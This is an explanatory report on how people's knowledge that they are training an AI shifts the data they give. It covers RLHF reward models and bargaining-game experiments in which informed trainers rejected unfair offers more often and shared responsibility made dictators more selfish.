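# How Knowing That One Is Training an AI Changes the Feedback People Give

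## How people's choices become training data

Many AI systems learn from records of human behaviour, such as which of two answers a person preferred, how they carried out a task, or how long they listened to a song. Developers generally treat these records as evidence of what people want or how they normally act. But people often respond differently when they believe an AI will learn from them, and the data reflects this difference.

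In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If they reject it, both players get nothing. After 24 rounds, the computer drew one and paid the player a bonus of 5% of what they had earned in it, so rejecting a $2 offer cost at most ten cents. Some players saw a webcam icon and text saying that the offer would help train an AI. They rejected low offers more often than players who saw the same offers without the icon.

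A developer who later finds that refusal in a dataset cannot tell whether the player dislikes $2 offers enough to refuse them in ordinary life or was trying to teach the AI something. The same doubt applies to data from any trainer, meaning anyone, paid or unpaid, whose choices, ratings or demonstrations a developer uses to train a model.

### Four kinds of human data

In a demonstration, a person performs a task and the model learns to imitate them. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe in their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. The data are pairs of a situation and the action the person took in it, and the learner fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. The model or agent then uses this rule, called its policy, to choose what to do in each situation. In one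 project, a hiker walked a forest trail wearing cameras, and the researchers labelled each image with the direction the hiker took. A quadrotor trained on the labelled images then flew down the trail by itself.

Rating or comparing a model's outputs takes less skill than writing good answers, because the trainers who do it, called raters, only have to recognise a good answer. Most raters are crowdsourced workers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but ordinary users do some of this work too. ChatGPT sometimes has a user pick the better of two responses, and the choice is presumably used to train a later model.

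People give live feedback to an agent while it acts. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to cross a grid. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between a mild electric shock and praise with treats, which the researchers coded as a number from −50 to 50. They also trained a physical robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. A person's feedback arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to, so the learning algorithm has to credit it to an earlier action. A live trainer also watches the learner get better or worse, unlike someone comparing two finished texts.

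The last kind is behaviour that a system records while people are doing something else. Music and video platforms learn from likes, skips and dwell time (how long someone stays with an item). Employers have also become interested in such data. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI agents. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, quotes the company as saying that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme after staff protests and an internal data leak. Meta's stated reason rests on the assumption that employees who know about the logging still use their computers as they otherwise would.

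These kinds overlap. The refusal of $2 could serve as a demonstration of how to respond to offers or as negative feedback on the offer itself, and Treiman and colleagues deliberately did not specify how the AI would learn from it. The kinds also differ in how likely people are to know that they are training something. Demonstrators, raters and live trainers almost certainly know, so a developer will rarely have any record of how the same people would have answered without knowing. Users of a music service may know, be partly aware, or never think about it.

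### Reward models and RLHF

Developers use people's comparisons to train language models mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a model that only continues text and train it to answer questions, using examples of questions with good answers. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, called the reward model. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model produces a single number that predicts how highly people would rate the answer. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

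The reward model scores answers in place of human raters, who are too slow to read nearly as many, so a limited set of human judgements guides a great deal of training.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. For problems with checkable answers, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of correctness supplies the reward. Some comparison labels come from other AI models. According to Lambert, human preferences matter most for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify. In these areas, nobody can detect a change in raters' responses by checking them against a right answer.

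To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a person picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If the strengths are written as exponentials of scores r_A and r_B, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a probability of about 73%, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on the differences between scores.

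The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a rater has a single score for each answer and judges the difference between scores with some noise, choosing more consistently when the difference is large. It also assumes that preferences are usually transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both transitivity and the assumption that only score differences matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". It is attractive because it yields a simple training objective.

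The formula includes the two answers but not the situation in which the person chose between them. Suppose raters would ordinarily pick A 73% of the time, but pick it 88% of the time when they believe their choices will shape a future model. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores then doubles from about 1 to about 2, so the reward model scores A further above B even though neither answer has changed.

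### The exogeneity assumption

Economists call a quantity exogenous when it comes from outside the system under study. The exogeneity assumption here is that a person's response depends on the item being judged and not on the algorithm that will learn from the response. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) states this for recommender systems as the assumption that a user will like a given video with the same probability whichever algorithm the platform uses.

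Platforms commonly treat a user's choices as their "ground-truth" taste. This assumes that the user follows a naive policy, which means that when offered an item Z, they pick whatever behaviour B gives the highest immediate payoff U(Z, B). A user who looks ahead also counts the payoff from the items that the algorithm will send later because of B. For example, a Spotify listener might skip a "guilty pleasure" song for fear of getting many more like it. The listener still enjoys the song, but the platform records the skip as dislike.

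Much of machine learning assumes, roughly, that people's choices reflect what they think of an item and not what they think the algorithm will do next. Without this assumption, data gathered under one system are a poor guide to what people would do under another. A working platform's own data make it hard to see when the assumption fails, because they record only behaviour, which mixes the two influences, and separating them takes an experiment.

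### The awareness effect

The quantity that such an experiment estimates is the awareness effect:

awareness effect = average response of people who hear that they are training an AI − average response of people who hear nothing of the kind, for the same items

Suppose 60 of 100 uninformed people accept an offer of $3, and 45 of 100 informed people do. The awareness effect on acceptance is then minus 15 percentage points. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so the groups are alike on average in everything except the message. The uninformed group can therefore serve as the baseline, an estimate of how the informed group would have behaved if they had not believed they were training a model.

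Testing each person twice can give misleading results, because the first session can affect behaviour in the second. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour in a later session that trained nothing. Even an uninformed group may not be a pure baseline. Cen and colleagues point out that people who habitually manage their recommendations at home may do so in the laboratory without prompting, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

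Some people who know they are training an AI try to make it fairer, while others try to make it behave badly. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and the company took it down within 16 hours. If a study included both kinds of people, their changes could cancel out, leaving an average effect near zero even though many individual answers had changed.

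Human data have other faults, most of which would remain if nobody knew about the training. The most familiar is random error. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters chose the better of two AI responses, and the experimenters sometimes swapped the chosen response for the other. Even participants who could describe the swap afterwards had missed it on most of the trials where it happened. Their choices matched the labels in an existing dataset only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These errors occur whether or not people believe they are training a model, and if they are equally common in both groups, subtracting one group's results from the other's removes them. But people who take more care because a model will learn from them make fewer errors, and that alone moves the percentage choosing each option away from 50%. This change counts as part of the awareness effect, even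 though nobody's opinion has changed.

Raters also have prejudices and habits of judgement that don't depend on knowing they are training an AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. If that labeller would do the same in a casual survey, the preference is part of the baseline, however much it harms the model.

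The training data also depends on who the raters are. When OpenAI gathered feedback for GPT-3, for instance, it selected annotators who tended to agree with one another. A different pool would have produced different scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that combining many people's comparisons yields a score that reflects the sampling and the method of aggregation, not a neutral "human preference". Hiring a more representative pool would help with this, but it would not remove the effect of awareness, since the new raters would also know what their ratings were for.

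The awareness effect comes from people's belief that they are training a system, whether or not they are. MacGlashan and colleagues scripted every step of their virtual dog in advance, so praise and scolding taught it nothing. Cen and colleagues played songs at random to all their participants, regardless of what they had told them about how the system learned. Both teams did this because, if the dog or the playlist had really adapted, people in different groups would soon have been reacting to different things, and it would have been impossible to tell how much of the difference came from belief. By definition, someone whose clicks train a model without their suspecting it shows no awareness effect.

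People told that they are training an AI may also change their behaviour because they guess what the experimenter or employer wants and supply it, which psychologists call a demand effect. A webcam icon beside an unfair offer, for example, could hint that the study is about fairness. Comparing informed with uninformed people does not by itself separate such guesses from a real wish to shape the AI, because the same message may prompt both. Researchers therefore look for changes that a participant eager to please would have had no reason to make. Cen and colleagues found that people who expected personalised recommendations clicked more on the player's other controls, such as pause and back, though no instruction had mentioned those clicks. Motives can be unclear even without a demand effect. Kool, who co-wrote the ultimatum-game studies, says in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans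 change their own behavior when training AI* that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that the experiment may only have brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers. The distinction matters less to a developer at first, since a demand effect among paid raters also ends up in the training data.

Writers on the subject often call the resulting shift a bias. In the narrow sense, this means only that responses depart from baseline behaviour. An experiment can show that they do, but not whether the baseline is the right thing to train on. A model meant to predict how people bargain over money needs the baseline, but the refusal of a $2 offer may be a better guide for a model that will make offers to people.

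## Bargaining experiments in which people believed they were training an AI

Much of the direct evidence for the awareness effect comes from three papers by Treiman and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. All three use the ultimatum game, so it helps to know how people play it when nobody mentions training.

### The ultimatum game

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. The proposer suggests the split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible. Real responders tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total. According to one prominent theory, low offers make people angry, and they give up the money to punish the proposer.

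The ultimatum game is useful for studying how people train an AI because changing an answer can cost them money. Responders who reject a $3 offer give up $3, whereas raters lose nothing by scoring an essay more harshly.

A rejection can also change later offers if the proposer is a program that learns. Suppose the program chooses the offer with the highest average earnings, calculated as the amount it keeps multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts. In an invented example with a $10 pot, 80% of responders accept $2 and 90% accept $4. Offering $2 earns the program an average of $8 × 0.8 = $6.40 and offering $4 earns $6 × 0.9 = $5.40, so it offers $2. If responders become stricter and only 50% accept $2, that offer earns an average of $4.00 and the program switches to $4. Someone who rejects $2 now may therefore be giving up $2 in return for better offers later, to themselves or to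 other people.

### Training an AI for oneself and for strangers

For the first experiment in their 2023 paper, Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They dropped four who had refreshed the page and seen both versions of the task, which left 110 people who were told they were training an AI and 103 who heard nothing about training. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with a human proposer and 12 with an AI, and the offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10. Following earlier studies, the researchers classed offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

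Both groups knew they could return for a follow-up session within a few weeks, when the bonus would rise from 5% to 15% of the earnings from one randomly drawn round. Only the trainers were told that their responses would train an AI and that they would encounter this AI in the follow-up. At the start of each round, trainers saw the webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI", and the icon stayed in the corner of the screen while they read the offer.

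People told they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than uninformed people did, but accepted fair offers at about the same rate. Across all offers, the evidence for a difference between the groups was borderline, with p = 0.064 in one statistical model and p = 0.04 in another. Here, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if being told this had no effect. There was stronger evidence that the effect of being told depended on whether the offer was fair (p = 0.003).

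Trainers could have had a selfish reason to reject low offers, since a fairer AI could earn them more in the follow-up. If each amount came up equally often, rejecting every unfair offer reduced a trainer's expected bonus by only 5 cents. In the follow-up, an AI that offered $5 instead of $2 would add 45 cents to the bonus if that round were drawn.

The second experiment tested whether trainers rejected low offers only to improve their own later earnings. In it, 127 people trained an AI that they would meet themselves, 107 trained an AI that only other participants would meet, and 101 were told nothing about training. People training for others rejected unfair offers about as often as people training for themselves. If later earnings had been the only motive, those training for others should have behaved like the uninformed group, because they had nothing to gain.

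| Groups compared, unfair offers only | Group sizes | Test result | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: trainers and uninformed | 110 and 103 | t = 2.62, p = 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2: training for self and uninformed | 127 and 101 | t = 4.67, p < 0.001 | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2: training for others and uninformed | 107 and 101 | t = 4.99, p < 0.001 | 0.69 |
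| Experiment 2: training for self and training for others | 127 and 107 | t = −0.39, p = 0.69 | 0.05 |

The last column is calculated from the test results and group sizes, and shows the gap between two groups relative to how much individuals vary in accepting unfair offers. People training for themselves had the same instructions in both experiments, but the effect was 0.36 in one and 0.62 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but it makes the size of the effect much less certain than its direction.

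Most of the effect clearly does not depend on meeting the AI again. Personal benefit may still matter despite the result in the last row, because with groups of this size the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two kinds of trainer.

Trainers in the second experiment also accepted fewer of the offers that the researchers had classed as fair. The difference was clear for people training for themselves (p < 0.001) and less clear for people training for others (p = 0.04). It came from offers of $4, since trainers accepted $5 and $6 as readily as everyone else. They seem to have wanted a nearly equal split. The first experiment showed no such difference at $4, so this finding is less certain.

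### Whether it matters who makes the offer

In the 2023 experiments, bargaining with an AI instead of a person made little difference, apart from any effect of training the AI. People accepted offers from the AI about as often as offers from human participants (p = 0.051 in the first experiment and p = 0.52 in the second).

Several earlier studies found that people tolerate unfair offers from a computer more readily than from a person, and one found the reverse. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their human proposers may not have seemed human enough to provoke anger, since participants saw only an anonymous silhouette. In some of the earlier laboratory studies, an actor sat across the table. Participants may also have been less engaged because they took part online.

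Later work on AI opponents has had mixed results. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that players generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people in a laboratory bargain over 100 points with another person or with an agent based on the language model GPT. The two sides took turns making offers for up to three stages, and the points lost value with each delay. Responders accepted unfair offers from the AI about as often as from people, but they accepted more of the AI's unfair offers when its earnings might go to another participant.

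*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that people playing with an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games it covers, including the ultimatum game. Fu and colleagues describe a repeated ultimatum game from 2025 in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans.

This disagreement does not undermine the training result, because both trainers and uninformed people played half their rounds against an AI, but it does affect how to describe the result. Treiman told Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* that "simply introducing the idea of AI into the interaction" was enough to change behaviour. In the 2023 experiments, the uninformed group were also introduced to the idea of AI, but they were not told that an AI would learn from them and had no webcam.

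### Rejections that continued after training had stopped

The 2024 paper reports five more experiments on training an AI proposer, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. People again changed their behaviour in ways that would push the AI towards fair proposals, whether or not they themselves could benefit.

Former trainers kept up their changed behaviour in a later session, which is hard to explain as strategy. Treiman and colleagues had told them that their responses would not train an AI this time, and rejecting an offer cannot improve an AI's later offers if no AI is learning.

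The researchers call the behaviour habitual, a word psychologists use for actions that people repeat in a familiar setting even after the original reason for them has gone. According to Washington University in St. Louis, the result interested Kool as an example of how habits form.

Habit is a reasonable explanation, but others also fit the result. After rejecting $3 for a whole session, people may have come to see it as an unacceptable offer, or they may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. Some may not have believed that the training had stopped. Giving former trainers a different bargaining task could help separate these explanations. A habit tied to the details of the original game should weaken in the new task, while a changed view of what counts as an acceptable offer should carry over.

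A study of a different game gives some reason to expect behaviour to carry over. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns most by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers told some players that their partner was a robot and others that it was a person. As the title indicates, the study found signs that how people treated a bot affected how they later treated people. Nobody in that game was teaching the bot, so the study supports only the general idea that behaviour learned with a machine can continue after the encounter.

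This persistence makes it harder for developers to measure baseline behaviour. Suppose a company surveys its raters to learn how they would answer if they weren't training anything, and promises never to use the survey as training data. Experienced raters might still answer as if they were training a model. The company would then see no difference between the survey and the ratings, and might wrongly conclude that knowing they were training an AI hadn't affected the raters' answers. New recruits who had never trained a model would make a better comparison group.

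### Training an AI to receive offers

People training an AI proposer may reject low offers because they care about fairness, or because they expect to face the AI again and selfishly want better offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) separated these motives by having people train an AI responder instead. Participants still decided whether to accept offers, but some were told that an AI would learn from them how to respond to offers, and that they or other participants would make proposals to it in a follow-up session.

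This changes what a selfish person should do, because accepting low offers pays more in both sessions. Suppose a trainer accepts $2 and the AI learns to do the same. The trainer gets the $2 and, as a proposer in the follow-up, can offer the AI $2 and keep $8. A trainer who instead teaches the AI to reject anything below $4 loses the $2 and can keep at most $6 in the follow-up.

Across three experiments, trainers rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that they were relying more on intuition than on calculation.

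The result also counts against some unselfish explanations. When the AI is a proposer, a trainer who rejects low offers may help the people who later receive its offers. But an AI responder that rejects low offers does not help the proposers who later face it, because they must give more of the money to a machine or risk getting nothing. A trainer who wanted other participants to earn as much as possible would have taught the AI responder to accept almost anything.

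It is less clear that these trainers acted without thought. The 2025 paper contrasts intuitive choices, which follow social norms, with deliberate choices, which aim at personal gain. But people can deliberate about things other than money. A trainer might think carefully, conclude that an AI should stand up to unfair treatment, and give up money to teach it to do so. This person would look the same in the data as someone who rejected $2 in a flash of annoyance. The choices show what people gave up, but finding out how they decided would take other evidence, such as whether they still reject the offers when they have very little time to think.

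### Why trainers reject more offers

In 2023, the researchers favoured the explanation that participants wanted to make AI fair, even for strangers. They also suggested reciprocity as a possible motive, since people may train a fair AI for others because they expect others to do the same for them. To test this, they proposed running the experiment with a single session, so that participants could not expect anything in return. The responder experiments already offer some evidence against reciprocity. Participants who were exchanging favours there would have trained the AI to accept low offers, because everyone who later made it a proposal would then earn more.

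Kool's simpler suggestion was that people already tend to reject unfair offers, and people will punish a machine even when they aren't trying to teach it anything. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as unfair humans. An algorithm doesn't suffer from losing money, so these people probably weren't calculating how much they would harm it.

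This helps explain why people reject low offers from an AI, but not why trainers do so more often than others. People who aren't told about the training see the same low offers and presumably feel the same annoyance. The training message must therefore have some further effect. It may make people think about how one ought to respond, or give them an excuse to act on anger they would otherwise suppress to keep a few cents.

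Trainers may also have had a rough idea that an AI learns by copying the people it watches. Someone who believes this might try to set a good example by rejecting an unfair offer, to show the AI that unfairness is wrong. The AI's later role in the game would hardly matter to them. This would explain why people rejected unfair offers whether the AI was a proposer or a responder, even if no one had worked out the consequences. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants about their motives in the 2024 experiments.

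Only trainers saw the picture of a webcam, so comparing them with uninformed people measures the combined effect of the picture and the training message. People who feel watched may try harder to look principled, whoever or whatever they think is watching. A third group who saw the same webcam with the words "Offer recorded" would show how much the picture contributes. Trainers were also reminded in every round that they were training an AI, whereas professional raters may go for hours without thinking about the future model. The experiments could therefore overstate the effect among people who know about the training but aren't constantly reminded of it.

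A demand effect is also possible, since participants who read "Offer used to train AI" 24 times might well have inferred that the researchers hoped they would teach the AI. The design makes this less likely. Every participant alternated between human and AI proposers, so the easiest guess was that the study compared the two. Participants eager to confirm that guess should have treated the proposers differently, and they mostly didn't. The trainers saw only their own version of the task and had no obvious way to know that other people were playing without the message.

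A purely selfish strategy is the least plausible explanation for these results. It does not explain the behavior of people training an AI that only others will meet, former trainers in a session without training, or people training a responder. All of these results fit the explanation that the training message somehow strengthens a general sense that one should not accept unfair treatment. It is still unclear whether that sense works through reflection, habit or a feeling of being watched.

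### Small stakes and an unspecified learner

Participants in the 2023 experiments could lose at most 15 cents by rejecting an unfair offer, and only if the computer drew that round. Other research has found that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. Treiman and colleagues therefore suggest that people may put their own earnings first once the stakes pass some threshold. The effect could be much smaller if each rejection cost a day's pay.

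For many kinds of training data, however, 15 cents is more realistic, because a person comparing two chatbot answers usually gives up nothing by choosing the one they think would set a better example. Experiments with high stakes would be relevant to workers whose demonstrations train a system that could affect their own income.

The researchers also did not tell trainers how the AI would learn, and the right way to teach it depends on how it learns. Rejecting low offers works well against the kind of program described earlier, which searches for the offer that earns it the most. It would backfire against a program designed to minimise the participant's earnings, because a responder who rejects $2 gets nothing. If the program imitated how people respond, rejections would teach it to reject low offers and would not directly affect the offers it made.

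Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew how the AI learns. For example, they predict that trainers would punish low offers more if the AI learned to maximise its own reward than if it learned to match people's sense of fairness. An experiment by Ozkes and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They told some people that the algorithm they were playing against imitated humans, told others that it optimised its gains, and gave the rest no explanation. The groups generally behaved the same way. These explanations concerned how an opponent plays, not how an AI learns, so the experiment does not settle the question, but it suggests that describing an algorithm may change behaviour less than one would expect.

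The results in all three papers come from a single game, in which people with similar ideas of fairness push the data in the same direction. Treiman and colleagues suggest also studying the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse the offer. They also mention the allocation of donated kidneys, which has no equivalent of a five-dollar split. Some people would give priority to the patient who has waited longest, some to the youngest, and others to the most urgent case. If knowing they were training an AI made people hold more firmly to their own principles, the data could become more divided without any change in the average answer.

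## How responsibility and personal stake change what trainers do

The economists Victor Klockmann, Alicia von Schenk and Marie Claire Villeval had people train an algorithm by playing the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. The dictator can treat the other player unfairly, whereas a responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game is objecting to unfair treatment. Being fair also costs the dictator money that nobody pays back.

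Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, varied whom the trained algorithm would affect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), they varied pivotality, which is how much one person's data determines what the trained model does. Every participant in both experiments knew they were training an algorithm, so neither experiment can measure the effect of knowing. The experiments measure how people with this knowledge respond when the consequences of the training change.

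### Thirty choices and a thirty-first

The participants were students at Goethe University Frankfurt who took part online in summer 2020. Each first completed five tedious searches for a pattern in a grid of zeros and ones, so both members of a pair did the same work for the points that one of them would later divide. The computer then made one of them the dictator, who chose between two fixed divisions in each of 30 rounds.

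In one round, the dictator could take 640 points and leave the receiver 410, or take 560 and leave the receiver 790. A hundred points were worth one euro, so a dictator who gave up €0.80 made the receiver €3.80 better off. The researchers called the option that paid the dictator more "selfish". The trade-off varied widely. At one extreme, the dictator gave up 40 points to give the receiver 380, and at the other, the dictator gave up 360 to give 120.

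In 18 of the 30 games, one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the receiver. The remaining 12 had no such conflict, and in six of them the "selfish" option paid both players more. The share of selfish choices in the 18 games is therefore a better measure of selfishness than the share in all 30.

After the 30 rounds, a random forest was trained on the dictator's choices. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each of which learns simple rules from a random part of the data. Here, ten trees used the payoffs in each option, along with their sums and differences, to predict what the dictator would choose in a 31st game, and the forest's choice was decided by a vote among them. The players were paid for that choice and for one of the 30 earlier rounds, drawn at random. The algorithm's one decision therefore counted as much toward their pay as the dictator's 30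 decisions combined.

The dictators knew that the algorithm would imitate them, whereas participants in the study by Treiman and colleagues had to guess how the AI would learn. A dictator who kept taking the 640 points could expect the forest to make the selfish choice in the 31st game too, for example by choosing 760 points for the dictator and 490 for the receiver over 440 for the dictator and 710 for the receiver. The imitation was fairly accurate: a forest trained on 24 of a dictator's choices correctly predicted about 82% of the other six.

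### Training an algorithm that will decide for future participants

The experiment on future participants had five groups. Some dictators learned that their choices would also help train the algorithm for a pair who would take part a few days later. Others also had a financial link to that pair, and some of these did not know whose payoff they would share.

| What the dictator knew about the algorithm | Dictators | Selfish choices, all 30 games | Selfish choices, 18 games with a conflict |
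|---|---|---|---|
| It decides for the dictator's own pair only | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| It also helps decide for a future pair | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| The same, and the dictator later receives half of what the future dictator gets from it | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of half the future receiver's payoff instead | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| It decides for the own pair only, with a 50% chance that dictator and receiver swap payoffs in round 31 | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% |

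Telling dictators about the future pair made no detectable difference (p = 0.85 for all games), and neither did paying them half of what the future dictator would receive. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a change of several percentage points in either direction, but there was no sign that dictators became fairer because the algorithm's decisions would affect strangers.

Selfish choices in the 18 games fell from 73% to 48% when dictators had a financial link to the future pair and did not know which side of it they would be on. This difference held up after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

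Economists use the term "role uncertainty" for not knowing which player's payoff one will receive. It gives even a selfish person some reason to be generous, but that reason was weak here. In the earlier example, the dictator chooses between 640 points for themselves and 410 for the receiver, or 560 and 790. If the algorithm will later make the same choice, a dictator who picks the generous option loses 80 points in the drawn round and another 80 in round 31. The dictator also receives half the payoff of either the future dictator, whose payoff falls by 80, or the future receiver, whose payoff rises by 380. That adds 75 points on average, so generosity still leaves the dictator 85 points worse off.

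For dictators who might swap payoffs within their own pair, by contrast, generosity earns 70 points on average. They lose 80 points in the drawn round, but in round 31 they have equal chances of losing 80 and gaining 380, which is worth 150 on average. Over all 30 games, someone interested only in money would choose the selfish option 70% of the time with a swap inside the pair and 80% of the time with a swap in the future pair. The dictators instead chose it more often with a swap inside the pair, 64% of the time compared with 59%.

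Klockmann and colleagues infer that money alone cannot explain the change. They compare the dictators' situation to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Uncertainty about their own position may have led dictators to think about everyone's. The researchers also mention another possible explanation, that anxious people overestimated their chance of ending up with the worse payoff. They prefer the first explanation, partly because the receiver often earned more than the dictator, so a swap would not necessarily have left the dictator worse off.

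The evidence that trainers took future strangers into account is weak. It rests on a comparison between the two groups facing a possible swap, which differed by 10 points in the 18 games (p = 0.039). That difference survived correction for multiple comparisons only at a looser threshold. There is much stronger evidence that an uncertain personal stake made people fairer, when information about other people's stakes alone had not.

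Dictators also took longer over their fairer choices. Those with an uncertain link to the future pair spent 13.9 seconds on each decision, while those who were certain to share the future dictator's payoff spent 9.9. Treiman and colleagues had concluded that trainers who gave up money to reject unfair offers were acting on intuition. Being fair to someone else may take more thought than getting angry about one's own treatment, although people also slow down when a choice is harder to calculate.

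### One trainer, two trainers or a hundred

The pivotality experiment kept the same 34 dictators as its reference group, since each had been the only person training the algorithm for their pair. It added three groups. In the first, each dictator shared the training with one earlier dictator, and the algorithm's decision also affected the earlier dictator's pair. In the second, each dictator supplied 1% of the training data, and 99 earlier dictators supplied the rest. In the third, each dictator alone trained an algorithm that decided for a different pair, while a stranger's choices trained the algorithm that decided for the dictator's own pair.

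| Who trained the algorithm | Whom the trained algorithm affected | Dictators | Selfish choices, all 30 games | Selfish choices, 18 games with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | Own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator alone | Another pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| The dictator and one other | Own pair and the other dictator's pair | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator and 99 others | Own pair | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |

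Dictators who shared the training were more selfish than sole trainers. In the 18 games, the difference was about 14 points, whether they shared the training with one person (p = 0.010) or with 99 (p = 0.019).

A dictator with a 1% share has less responsibility for what the algorithm does, but also less influence over their own later payment. Klockmann and colleagues thought that dictators might make up for this by taking more money in the 30 rounds. If so, the extra selfishness would be a response to incentives rather than to reduced responsibility.

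The group that trained an algorithm for another pair separates the two explanations. These dictators could not affect their own later payment, so their financial position was close to that of the dictators with a 1% share, but they were wholly responsible for what the algorithm did to two other people. They behaved much like people training for themselves (p = 0.69 in the 18 games). If incentives had driven the change, they should have been about as selfish as the dictators with a 1% share. The published averages and standard errors give a gap of 8 points between them and the 1% group across all games, with p at about 0.03.

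The researchers also fitted a model of how much weight dictators placed on the receiver's money:

value of an option = (1 − w) × dictator's points + w × receiver's points

The weight w is β when the dictator is ahead and α when the dictator is behind. For sole trainers, β was 0.394 and α was 0.082. Taking 640 points and leaving 410 is therefore worth 0.606 × 640 + 0.394 × 410, or about 549. Taking 560 and leaving 790 is worth 0.918 × 560 + 0.082 × 790, or about 579, so a typical sole trainer would lean towards the generous option. For dictators with a 1% share, β was 0.253 and α was −0.050, which means they slightly resented a receiver who was ahead of them. For them, the same options are worth about 582 and 549, so a typical dictator in this group would lean towards the selfish one.

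*Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025), the version published in the *European Economic Review*, again attributes the change to a weaker sense of responsibility, which serves as an excuse for selfishness. It connects this with the bystander effect, the tendency to help less when others could help instead. Trainers would think that the algorithm will turn out selfish or fair whatever they do, so they may as well take the money.

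This excuse should apply only to training the algorithm. Every choice in the first 30 rounds also had a chance of being paid out to a real receiver, and the dictator was entirely responsible for that payment in all four groups. Yet dictators treated the receiver worse when their choices were only part of the training data. Perhaps being the only trainer made people see each choice as a precedent, which led them to treat the current receiver better as well.

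Surprisingly, sharing with one person had as large an effect as sharing with 99. If people had adjusted their behaviour to their actual influence, those with half the data should have fallen between those with sole influence and those who shared it with 99 others. They may instead have cared about whether the result was theirs alone. But each group had only about 30 dictators, and the half-share group also affected a second pair, so a gradual decline remains possible.

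Chance differences between the groups are a more serious concern. Economics students tended to choose selfishly more often, and they made up 34% of the reference group but about half of the two groups that shared the training. When the researchers adjusted for field of study, semester, age and gender, the increase in selfish choices across all games shrank from 8.9 to 6.5 points for dictators with a 1% share and from 7.0 to 5.9 for those with half. The evidence for both increases became borderline. However, the reference group does not seem to have been unusually generous. In the other experiment, the dictators who faced no possible swap were also the only trainers for their own pair. They chose selfishly in 68% and 73% of the 18 games, still below the 80% among dictators who shared the training.

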